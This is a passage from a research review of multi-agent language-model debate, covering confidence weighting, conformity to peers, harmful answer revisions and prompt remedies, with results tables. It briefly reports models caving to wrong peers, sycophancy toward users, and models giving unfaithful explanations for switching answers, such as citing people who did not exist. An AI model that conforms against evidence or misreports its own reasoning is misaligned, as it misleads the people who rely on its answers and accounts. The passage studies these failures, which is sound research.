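Zhu and colleagues' other method changes the answers that enter the debate. They take ten first answers instead of five, then keep the set of five with the most distinct answers. This raised the share of questions on which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. The method does not alter the martingale, which describes what happens after the debate has started.

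A higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, did not have this effect. Qwen often gave the same answer in different words, or in Chinese or Korean.

Selecting for diversity discards information about which answer is most common. Suppose six of the ten first answers are the right one, A, and the others are B, C, D and E. A vote among the ten would easily choose A. The selection keeps one of each, so only one of the five agents starts the debate with A.

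*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this trade-off. Compared with a vote on the first answers, debate gains a question when it recovers a right answer that only a minority gave or finds one that nobody gave, and it loses a question when it overturns a right vote. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the vote is right on 70, the right answer is outvoted on 12, and nobody gives it on 18. If debate recovers 6 of the 12 and finds 1 of the 18 but overturns 4 of the 70, the net gain is three questions. Diverse first answers increase the number of right minority answers available, but do not guarantee that debate will recover them.

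In ordinary debates, initial diversity predicted improvement very weakly. Across 26,624 cases, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.070 between the two for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama. Both correlations are statistically significant, but each accounts for less than 1% of the variation in improvement.

### Results of the trained debates

The table gives accuracy in per cent. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, HellaSwag tests the ability to pick the most likely continuation of a text, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and ARC-Challenge has school science questions. The training did not include GPQA or ARC-Challenge. The control had the diverse first answers and similar training, but without the reward for confidence.

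| | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag | MMLU | GPQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | | |
| One agent | 90.8 | 78.4 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 29.8 | 80.5 |
| Plain debate | 84.7 | 72.7 | 69.8 | 72.7 | 33.9 | 88.2 |
| Vote | 90.8 | 80.8 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 33.5 | 88.0 |
| Control | 89.3 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 75.2 | 35.3 | 88.9 |
| Confidence | 91.0 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 76.9 | 35.0 | 91.1 |
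| Confidence and diversity | 93.2 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 76.9 | 36.1 | 89.0 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | | |
| One agent | 79.7 | 70.3 | 67.6 | 70.1 | 26.6 | 78.0 |
| Plain debate | 85.0 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 31.6 | 80.2 |
| Vote | 87.0 | 71.8 | 68.6 | 71.1 | 29.0 | 83.2 |
| Control | 89.1 | 74.7 | 67.7 | 70.0 | 35.0 | 83.2 |
| Confidence | 88.2 | 73.4 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 35.2 | 88.2 |
| Confidence and diversity | 89.0 | 75.2 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 35.2 | 85.4 |

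Zhu and colleagues write that their methods consistently beat both plain debate and the vote. The table supports this well for plain debate. The two methods together also beat the vote in every column, by an average of 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama, but Llama's lead is only 0.2 points on both HellaSwag and MMLU. Confidence alone beats the vote by 0.2 points for Qwen on both GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, and trails it by 0.1 for Llama on HellaSwag. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so leads this small could be chance.

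Diversity alone did worse than the vote on MMLU, by 2.1 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. One would expect this loss if the selection breaks up correct majorities.

The control, which lacks the confidence reward, is the best evidence on what confidence adds. With diverse first answers in both cases, the reward added an average of 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. Llama's largest gain over the vote was 6.2 points on GPQA, but the control gained 6.0 points there. So confidence probably helps, but a good part of Llama's improvement comes from general training in how to revise an answer.

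The vote also used much less computation, with five runs of the model compared with 25 for five rounds of debate, or 30 with the extra first answers.

It is unclear how far the result extends beyond this setting. Both models are small and date from 2024. The training requires thousands of questions with known answers and access to the model's weights, so users of most commercial models could not repeat it. Identical copies also share a confidence scale from the start, whereas different models would first have to learn one.

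### Other ways around the theorem

Stated confidence is only one way to give right answers more weight. Zhao and colleagues describe a more general version, in which an agent adds extra weight to each answer after checking the evidence for it. An agent that can recognise a good argument therefore doesn't need confidence figures from the others. Its belief in the right answer rises if that answer's share of the extra weight is larger than its current belief. For example, if the counts are 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, extra weights of 2 and 1 raise the belief from 0.60 to 8/13, or about 0.62.

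In AceMAD, the system from *Breaking the Martingale Curse* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent privately states its own belief and predicts the average belief of the others. The better the prediction, the more the agent's weight grows. The idea is that an agent that has the right answer to a trick question may also be able to predict the wrong answer the others will give, while the others expect everyone to agree with them.

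For example, suppose one agent is sure of the right answer to a two-option question and correctly predicts that the other four will all be sure of the wrong one. Its prediction scores 1. Each of the four predicts full agreement, but one of its four peers disagrees, so its prediction scores 1 − (0.25² + 0.25²), or 0.875. Every round multiplies an agent's weight by e to the power of twice its score, and the final vote squares the weights. If no agent changes its beliefs, after three rounds the lone agent's vote counts about 4.5 times as much as each of the others, so it outvotes the other four combined.

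Under this calculation, a lone agent that expects to be outnumbered would win even if it were wrong. The tests could not measure how often this happens on ordinary questions, because Liu and colleagues used only questions that a single agent got right less than 40% of the time. The majority is usually wrong on such questions, so a method that favours minorities has a large advantage.

With GPT-4o-mini, three rounds of AceMAD averaged 43.3% over the six sets of hard questions, compared with 29.6% for the best ordinary debate. (The paper gives AceMAD's average as 49.9%, which doesn't match its six reported scores.) A version that used only the agents' own confidence scored 34.0%, so predicting peers seems to improve accuracy on these questions. AceMAD's results were unstable with a larger model, Qwen3-235B, which scored 69.7% on medical questions after two rounds and 27.1% after three.

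*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence to decide whether to hold a debate at all. A leader agent first answers alone. If the token probabilities of its answer indicate enough doubt, it consults one peer at a time until the doubt is gone. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the leader's belief need not equal the average of the beliefs it hears. That doesn't guarantee the leader's belief will rise, since a worse peer could lower it.

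Yoa and colleagues guarantee a gain in accuracy by adding assumptions. For example, if the leader is uncertain on 30% of questions, a consulted peer has the right answer on half of those, and reading that answer raises the leader's accuracy by 20 points, then overall accuracy rises by at least 0.3 × 0.5 × 20, or 3 points. The guarantee also assumes that consulting peers who are all wrong does no harm on average, which rules out the harmful revisions that make debate risky. The system's practical advantage is its low token use, about 1.3 times that of a single agent.

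Newer models may also depart from the theorem without any special weighting. Zhao and colleagues found no gain over the vote in debates among copies of Qwen2.5-3B, but a lasting gain with Qwen3-4B, a later model of similar size. With Qwen3-4B, plain debate averaged 74.8% over eight question sets, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers that used the same amount of computation. Most of that lead comes from one set of 60 questions on moral judgement, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Over the other seven sets, debate leads by an average of only 0.8 points.

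## When agents give up their own answer for a peer's

Real agents follow some of their peers' answers much more readily than others, whereas agents in the counting model of debate give every peer's answer the same weight. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) measured this with a single peer in *Herd Behavior*.

They had GPT-4o-mini answer about 19,000 multiple-choice questions, some factual and some about opinions or social situations, and recorded the probability it gave each option. Then they asked each question again and added a fictional peer's answer, which they picked from the agent's own ranking of the options.

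| Peer's answer | Answers that changed | Accuracy on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No peer | – | 49% |
| Agent's first choice | 3% | 49% |
| Agent's second choice | 48% | 45% |
| Random option | 33% | 46% |
| Agent's least likely option | 29% | 48% |

These averages combine question sets with very different results. When the peer gave the agent's second choice, the agent changed 51% of its answers on MMLU-Pro but only 9% on ARC-Challenge, where it was right 93% of the time when answering alone.

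Cho and colleagues conclude that agents switch most when their own confidence is low and their "perceived confidence" in the peer is high. Perceived confidence here is the probability that the agent itself gave to the peer's answer before reading anything from the peer. The term is misleading, because the peer never says how sure it is. The result therefore means that an agent switches most easily to an answer it already considered almost as likely as its own.

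Suppose a peer answers B, and reading that answer triples the weight an agent puts on B. An agent that had A at 50% and B at 40% will switch to B, because B's weight rises to 120, against 50 for A. An agent that had A at 90% and B at 5% will stay with A, because B's weight rises only to 15. The peer is equally persuasive in both cases, but the second agent started with a larger gap between A and B.

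This also helps explain why accuracy fell so little. On MMLU-Pro, half of the answers changed, but accuracy only went from 45% to 41%. Harmful revisions therefore outnumbered beneficial ones by four per 100 questions, and the other changes either cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Some of the loss also comes from the design, because the peer always gives the model's second choice, which is presumably right less often than its first.

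Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in four other OpenAI models, and *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in current models. Every model in that study conformed strongly when the peers' answer was close to its own and hardly at all when the peers' answer was far from it.

### How sure the peer sounds

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, tested whether a peer's expressed confidence matters by varying how peers worded their answers. They asked four small open models questions that each had previously answered correctly, this time after every other participant in the conversation had given the same wrong answer. The other participants gave just the answer ("Kings"), put it neutrally ("I think it is Kings"), sounded confident ("I am sure it is Kings") or sounded doubtful ("I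 guess it's Kings").

On MMLU, models conformed more to the neutral wording than to the bare answer, and still more to the confident wording. Doubtful peers made Gemma 2 and Llama 3 conform less than neutral peers did, but made Mistral and Qwen2 conform more.

A much larger study found that confidence had the opposite effect. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, also using scripted peers and questions that each model had answered correctly alone. One of their three test sets, SimpleQA, has short factual questions without answer options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that models replaced with the peers' wrong answer.

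| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| A wrong majority and one right peer | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong peers, bare answer | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong peers, very certain | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong peers, one-line reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

On every test set, at least 21 of the 23 models were less persuaded by peers that claimed to be certain than by peers that just gave the answer. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that models treat asserted confidence as grounds for suspicion. But they used only one prompt template per condition, so the models may have reacted to the wording of that template. Together, the two studies don't support a general rule about whether confident language makes a peer more persuasive.

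The studies do agree that agents are more likely to keep answers they are confident in. In Zhu and colleagues' conformity study, models started out more confident on the questions where they never changed their answer. Hussain and Nielbo found that conformity was higher in MMLU subjects where accuracy was lower, with a correlation of −0.92 across the 57 subjects. Lucky guesses explain part of this, because a model that guessed has little basis for keeping its answer. But even among answers that models had kept when one peer was wrong, 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA changed when four peers were wrong.

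### Several peers at once

Hussain and Nielbo's table shows that the damage increases with the number of wrong peers and that one right peer helps. In other tests, the effect of the number of peers depends on how the prompt presents them.

Cho and colleagues showed an agent answers from several peers. Some matched the agent's first answer, and the rest matched its second choice. The prompt presented the peers' answers in one of five ways: as counts, as percentages, as a list of names under each answer, one by one, or one by one with reasons. On factual questions, agents changed 30% of their answers when they read reasons and 21–22% otherwise. On opinion questions, reasons made almost no difference.

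When agents saw their peers' answers as counts or percentages, they mostly sided with the larger group. When they read the answers one by one, they switched often only when two or fewer peers agreed with them. When they also saw reasons, the number of peers on each side had almost no effect. On factual questions, the correlation between switching and the margin of support (agreeing peers minus disagreeing peers) was −0.37 with percentages and −0.07 with reasons. Agents should give a good argument more weight than a headcount, but these figures don't show whether good arguments moved them more than bad ones.

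Agents also switched answers more often when the prompt listed the disagreeing peers first, although the information was the same. A developer who passes answers along in an arbitrary order therefore influences the result.

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, ten peers often had no more influence than five, and sometimes had less.

Cho and colleagues also argue that switching answers can help a group. They ran groups of five agents on 500 MMLU-Pro questions that the model was unsure about. In one version, agents saw their peers' reasons, the peers were described as having graduate degrees, and disagreeing answers came first. In another, agents saw answers without reasons, the peers were described as having high school diplomas, and agreeing answers came first. Agents changed 63% of their answers in the first version, and the groups got 29% of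 the questions right. In the second, agents changed 36% of their answers, and the groups got 16% right.

Reasons are a more likely explanation than agents switching answers. A group's answer counted as right only if all five agents agreed on it, and agents that reasoned step by step without any exchange already scored 23%. They agreed less often than agents did after the exchange with reasons, but about 82% of their unanimous answers were right, compared with 54% after that exchange.

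### Harmful revisions in real debates

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, replaced scripted peers with real ones and had three agents debate for two rounds. They formed ten teams from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, listed from strongest to weakest. Each team answered 100 questions from each of three test sets, with five repetitions. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote on the final ones.

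Debate lowered the vote's accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and test set: all ten on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. Many of the changes were no larger than their standard errors of about two points. The largest drop was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Accuracy for teams of three GPT agents changed by less than one point on every test set.

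Debate looks worse when compared with the team's best member working alone. GPT-4o-mini alone got 82.6% on MMLU, while a team of GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral agents got 65.8% by voting and 58.8% after debating. Five of the teams combined GPT-4o-mini with weaker models. Of their 15 results across the three test sets, only one beat GPT-4o-mini alone, by 1.4 points.

Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and that an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. This happened even though they used the "additional advice" wording that had made Du and colleagues' agents keep their own answers longer. Offering the agents a reward for correct answers did not help either.

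Counts of revisions can mislead, however, because a team that starts with 80% right answers has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. The rates that matter are the share of right answers that agents change to wrong ones and the share of wrong answers that they correct. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured both rates in debates among ten copies of one model.

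The debates lasted three rounds. From the second round on, each agent read the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasons, with the most confident first. In one control, agents revised alone, seeing only their own previous answers. In another, they read reasons that other agents had written about unrelated problems. A vote decided the result in each case. GSM-Hard contains word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains questions from five technical subjects. All figures are percentages.

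| | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Unrelated reasons | Revising alone | Harmful revision in debate | Beneficial revision in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM-Hard** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| **MMLU-Hard** | | | | | | |
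| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

Debate did worse than revising alone in all six rows, though the two Llama gaps could be due to chance. It also used two to three and a half times as many tokens. Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard more than doubled with debate, but it improved just as much when agents revised without reading a peer's answer, so the gain is not evidence that debate helped.

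In three rows, beneficial revision was more frequent than harmful revision and debate still lost. Bertalanič and Fortuna blame the final vote for this. Simple arithmetic explains part of it. If a share *p* of answers is right, *h* is the harmful rate and *b* the beneficial rate, one round changes accuracy by

(1 − p)b − ph.

The net change in accuracy is zero when p = b/(b + h). For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, this balance point is 59%. A single agent starts at 57.3%, so a round of debate adds only about 0.7 points, even though the beneficial rate is almost 1.5 times the harmful rate. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, the balance point is only 13%, so debate lowered the agents' accuracy.

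Bertalanič and Fortuna also find that teams discard right answers. On MMLU-Hard, at least one Ministral agent ended with the right answer on 81.0% of the questions, but the vote was right on only 62.0%. This gap is weak evidence that the teams discarded what they knew, because ten agents guessing at random among four options would include the right one 94% of the time. On GSM-Hard, the figures were 53.0% and 20.7%. That loss looks real, because the answers are numbers and are hard to guess by luck.

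### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) directly compared the two kinds of revision. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, read answers from six scripted peers and answered again. The peers were all correct, all wrong or mixed.

| | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
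|---|---|---|
| Mixed peers | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| Unanimous peers | 62.9% (all wrong) | 51.5% (all right) |
| Difference | 47.3 points | 18.8 points |

Qu and colleagues conclude that agreement among peers misleads models much more than it corrects them. However, their baseline of mixed peers favored the right answer, because three peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong one. This baseline already encourages agents to keep right answers and correct wrong ones, so it makes the effect of wrong peers look larger and the effect of right peers look smaller.

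Comparing only the unanimous groups leaves a gap of 11 points, and the models differ widely. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, so it followed the group almost regardless of whether its own answer was right. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4% and corrected 5.0%. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which could limit how much peers can help.

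Hussain and Nielbo's larger models were instead easier to correct than to mislead. Unanimous wrong peers made models abandon 25.1% of their right answers on MMLU, while unanimous right peers corrected 59.6% of their wrong ones. The figures were 58.9% and 70.0% on GPQA, and 82.2% and 94.3% on SimpleQA. So models are not always easier to mislead than to correct. In both studies, unanimous peers strongly influenced models whether the peers were right or wrong.

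Unanimous peers can also make wrong agents agree with each other. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, agents changed 56.8% of their initially wrong answers to the wrong answer that all six peers gave. A group that began with several different errors could end up with the same error, which a vote can no longer correct.

### Stubborn and easily swayed

Users see language models both defend mistakes and give in at the first objection. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* that one model can do both, depending partly on whether its earlier answer is visible. The team, from Google and University College London, mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model.

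The model chose between two latitudes for a city. It then received advice from a fictional second model, along with that adviser's accuracy, from 50% (a coin flip) to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. In half the conditions, the prompt still contained the model's first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

When given opposing advice, the model changed 39.2% of its answers if it could see its first answer and 85.0% if it couldn't. When it could see its first answer and the advice was blank, it never changed. Seeing its earlier answer was enough to raise its confidence in that answer by about 21 points. On a simple task, when Kumaran and colleagues replaced its correct answer with a wrong one, the model corrected most of the errors, so it was not just copying the answer it saw.

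They compared the model with an ideal observer that updates by Bayes' rule. If the model's confidence in its answer is *c* and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees, the new confidence should be

c(1 − a) / (c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a).

A model should switch to an adviser's answer only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's own confidence. If a model is 80% confident and a 70% accurate adviser disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched far too readily. When a 50% accurate adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer more often than not unless its confidence was above 77%. The cut-off was 92% for a 60% accurate adviser and 96% for a 70% accurate one.

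When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence, on average, 2.58 times as far as it should have. Supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. When the answer was visible, opposing advice still moved confidence 2.0 times as far as it should have, after allowing for the extra confidence from seeing the answer.

These averages show how a model can be stubborn and still yield to advice. In the example, the model's confidence should fall 17 points, from 80% to 63%. With its answer hidden, the model would overreact, dropping to about 37% and switching answers. With its answer visible, it would lose about 34 points to the advice and gain 21 from seeing its own answer, ending at about 67%. It would then keep its answer and be slightly too confident, even though it had overreacted to the advice.

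Experiments that don't show an agent its earlier answer may therefore exaggerate how easily it would switch in a debate. Cho and colleagues seem to do this, since they define the revised answer as depending only on the question and what the peers say.

GPT-4o both held on to visible answers and overreacted to advice. OpenAI's o1-preview also held on to visible answers, but Kumaran and colleagues could not test it for overreaction because they had no access to its probabilities. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. Every adviser in these experiments gave only an answer and a stated accuracy, so the exact multipliers may not apply to a peer that gives reasons.

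### Telling agents to resist

A developer can try to prevent harmful revisions by changing the prompt. Hussain and Nielbo tested six such remedies, both when the peers all agreed on a wrong answer and when they all agreed on the right one. The table shows the change on MMLU in percentage points.

| Remedy | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Add a peer with a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
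| Summarise the peers' answers in one line | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Give the agent a more assertive persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Ask the agent to reflect | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Ask it to change only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Ask it to reason step by step first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The first five remedies made agents less likely to change their answers in general. Zhu and colleagues introduced the first two in their conformity study and found that both reduced conformity. However, they tested these remedies only against wrong peers on factual questions, so an agent that never changed its answer in response to peers would have scored perfectly.

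More stubbornness could still improve accuracy overall. Suppose an agent is right 75% of the time, and it is as likely to face unanimous wrong peers when it is right as unanimous right peers when it is wrong. Per 100 such confrontations, reflection would preserve 0.75 × 7.9, or 5.9, correct answers and prevent 0.25 × 15.3, or 3.8, corrections, for a net gain of about 2 correct answers. With good enough peers or a weak enough agent, reflection would reduce accuracy.

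Step-by-step reasoning is the exception to this trade-off, but only on some questions. In the 20 MMLU subjects where an agent can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, models using it kept 7.2 points more of their right answers and corrected 9.6 points more of their wrong ones. In the other 37 subjects, which mostly require recall, neither figure changed reliably. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the pattern, so the split warrants some caution, but an independent rater who knew only their criterion classified 56 of the 57 the same way. On GPQA, where the models rarely reach a correct derivation, those using reasoning kept 4.7 points more of their right answers but corrected 10.0 points fewer of their wrong ones.

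In Qu and colleagues' smaller models, step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5% when all peers were wrong, but it also made agents less likely to accept corrections. A final request to reflect lowered harmful revision to 41.2%, and it lowered beneficial revision from 52.7% to 33.4% when all peers were right. Blunt instructions had even less effect in Cho and colleagues' groups, where agents on MMLU-Pro switched answers 55% of the time whether told "Please be agreeable" or "Please be stubborn."

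### Limiting who hears whom

If peers with wrong answers cause the harm, a system could stop agents from reading them, but nobody knows during the debate which peers are wrong. Having each agent read fewer peers isn't enough. When Bertalanič and Fortuna had each Qwen agent read two, four or nine peers, debate never did better than having agents revise their answers alone.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, train a controller to choose the peers. Their system, DEAR, does not use stated confidence, because a confident wrong agent could spread its error. After each round it measures how similar every two agents' conclusions are, and how similar their reasoning is, and averages the two scores. If *e*(*i*, *j*) is the result for agents *i* and *j*, and there are *V* agents, the controller receives

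b(i, j) = e(i, j)/(E + V) and u(i) = V/(E + V),

where *E* is the sum of agent *i*'s similarity scores. The first number represents how strongly agent *i* leans towards agent *j*, and the second represents its uncertainty. With three agents, suppose Agent 1 has a similarity of 0.9 with Agent 2 and 0.3 with Agent 3. Its leanings are 0.21 and 0.07, and its uncertainty is 0.71.

The controller uses these numbers from all the agents to decide separately for each agent which peers' responses it will read in the next round. A second controller adjusts how random each agent's output is. Both controllers learn by reinforcement, with a reward that depends on whether the final answer is right, while the language models stay unchanged.

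Wu and colleagues tested DEAR on four sets of mathematics problems and four sets of other questions, and report higher accuracy than existing debate methods with far fewer tokens. DEAR also changes the randomness of the output, so some of the overall gain may come from that rather than from limiting which agents read each other. The controllers' inputs measure agreement, not correctness. The controllers can learn which patterns of agreement tended to precede mistakes in training, but those patterns may differ for other models or kinds of question.

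### Refusing to act on weak agreement

A system can also let the agents debate as usual and then decide whether to trust the result. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) do this with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. In each of four rounds, every agent states a probability for each option, and the system averages the three agents' figures.

The system then keeps every option whose average probability is above a threshold. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it passes them to a person, and if none remain, it requests a full review.

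The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses questions with known answers. Each question's score is 1 minus the average probability that the agents gave to the right option. With 99 questions and a target of 95%, the method uses the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the system keeps every option with an average probability of at least 0.20.

Under this threshold, three agents that all prefer A can still fail to settle a question. If their averages are 0.60 for A and 0.30 for B, both options remain, and a person decides. With 0.85 for A and 0.10 for B, the system would act on A. Majority voting would choose A in both cases.

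Among questions on which the agents initially disagreed, 23.9% ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. With a 95% target, the system declined to act on 81.9% of all wrong unanimous answers in the last round. Its practical value also depends on how many right answers it sends for review, since a system that sent every question to a person would catch every wrong answer.

The system's accuracy on questions it settled before the last round was 90.0–96.8% across eight MMLU-Pro subjects, up to 22.1 points higher than the accuracy of acting as soon as the agents agreed. Wang and colleagues make clear that accuracy rose because the system left uncertain questions to people, not because the reasoning improved.

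Simple cut-offs, such as acting only when the top option's average probability is high enough, caught about as many wrong agreements as conformal prediction did. But conformal prediction also guarantees that, in any round chosen in advance, the options it keeps will include the right answer at least 95% of the time, averaged over questions like those used to set the threshold. When only one option remains, it may be right less than 95% of the time, and the guarantee does not cover a system that stops at the first round in which this happens.

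## Whether agents yield to the source or to the repeated answer

An agent that reads "Alice: the answer is B" sees both an answer and who gave it. If it then switches to B, either could be the cause, and most conformity tests cannot separate the two.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a typical conformity benchmark with 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answers each question first alone and then after six scripted agents have all given the same answer, which is right in one version and wrong in another. Two longer versions also give the agents a track record. In "Trust", they are right in the earlier rounds and wrong in the last one, and in "Doubt", they are wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last one. The conformity rate is the share of questions the model got right alone but wrong in the test. Across five large models,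 it averaged 23.5% with wrong agents and no track record, 31.3% in Trust and 47.2% in Doubt. "Conformity" is an odd name for the Doubt result, because a model that gets the final question wrong has moved away from the agents' answer.

Weng and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B. System prompts describing an independent thinker helped both models. Asking the models to double-check cut Llama's Trust rate from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen's from 30.5% to 45.0%. Weng and colleagues call their benchmark a "necessary, yet not sufficient" test for conformity. Among other things, the benchmark lacks a version in which the wrong answer appears but no agent gives it.

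### The same wrong answer without a speaker

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, ran that missing version on six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using seven question sets. A model first reads a multiple-choice question, and Hu and Qu record the probability it gives each option letter, taking the most probable letter as its first answer. They leave this answer in the conversation, insert a block of text, ask the question again and record the probabilities a second time. Because they always take the most probable letter, random sampling cannot cause a change in the answer. The block normally has six lines asserting whichever wrong option was most probable in the first reading.

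The answer stays the same while the attribution changes. The lowest level repeats "The answer is B" six times, with a note that this text appeared before the final answer. The next level attributes the lines to "Person 1" through "Person 6", the third to named people who chat ("Alice: I'm fairly sure the answer is B"), and the highest to a panel of expert professors.

| Text before the second reading | Right answers that became wrong |
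|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| An option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| Wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer, "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer, named people chatting | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer, expert panel | 79.4% |

Most of the harmful revision remained when the answer was not attributed to a speaker, and adding "Person" labels reduced it. The nonexistent option, such as "(E)" on a question with options A to D, did no more harm than neutral reminders, so the models needed a real option to switch to. Exact wording mattered little, since the rate was 65.9% when Hu and Qu phrased each of the six lines differently.

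Individual models varied widely around these averages. Llama-3.1-8B went from 68.6% without a speaker to 77.8% with "Person" labels and 98.3% with experts. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 91.8%, 60.9% and 95.4%.

Another of Hu and Qu's results suggests that 66.5% overstates how persuasive the bare answer is. When the six unattributed lines asserted the *right* answer, models still abandoned 25.7% of their right answers. Agreement can hardly have persuaded them to switch, so the interruption itself must unsettle some answers. Subtracting the corresponding loss in each condition gives a rough estimate of the asserted answer's effect: 41 points without a speaker, 33 with "Person" labels, 51 with named people and 64 with experts. By this estimate, the bare answer has about two thirds of the expert panel's effect, compared with 84% by the raw rates. The claim in the paper's title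 still holds, but a speaker with some standing adds more than the raw rates suggest.

The same caution applies to the test without answer options, which Hu and Qu ran on two of the models. The models changed 75.4% of their right answers after seeing the unattributed answer, but they also changed about 49% when simply asked to double-check.

It is also debatable whether the bare version has no speaker, since somebody must have put the text into the conversation and a model could treat it as a hint from the user. Hu and Qu tried to rule this out with two models by adding a short description of where the six lines came from. The harmful revision rate was 97.0% with no description, 91.5% for "a person" and 98.9% for a retrieved reference, but only 52.0% for an unrelated random string. They argue that the models cannot be assuming a hidden speaker in the bare version because its rate is already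 near the top, but this does not follow, since a user's hint might be about as persuasive as a reference.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, makes the hint reading plausible. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), an unsupported claim persuades models more when it comes from the user than from a neutral third party, and an apparently credible outside source is far more persuasive than either. If models treat unattributed text as the user's, this matches the order Hu and Qu found, with "Person" labels the least persuasive, text with no speaker next, and experts the most. Models in the sycophancy experiments also followed a source more often when its stated past accuracy was higher.

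Both sets of results fit the idea that models treat an inserted answer as evidence and give it more weight when the source seems reliable. But the models weigh it badly, since even a random string, which is no evidence, changed half of the right answers.

Models' explanations for switching do not settle whether they yielded to the source or to the repeated answer. Hu and Qu collected such explanations and found that when there had been no speaker, 95.0% gave subject-matter reasons, only 1.4% acknowledged that the model had reconsidered, and 2.9% cited people who did not exist. In BenchForm, Llama3-70B reported being influenced in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2-72B in seven of 260. This gap probably reflects how the two models describe themselves more than how they reached their answers.

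### Copies of a line and extra speakers

If models count agreeing speakers, six speakers who agree should persuade them more than one line repeated six times. Hu and Qu compared harmful revision rates in these two cases for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using questions from ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro.

| Lines with the wrong answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line repeated, no speaker | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
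| A different named speaker for each line | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

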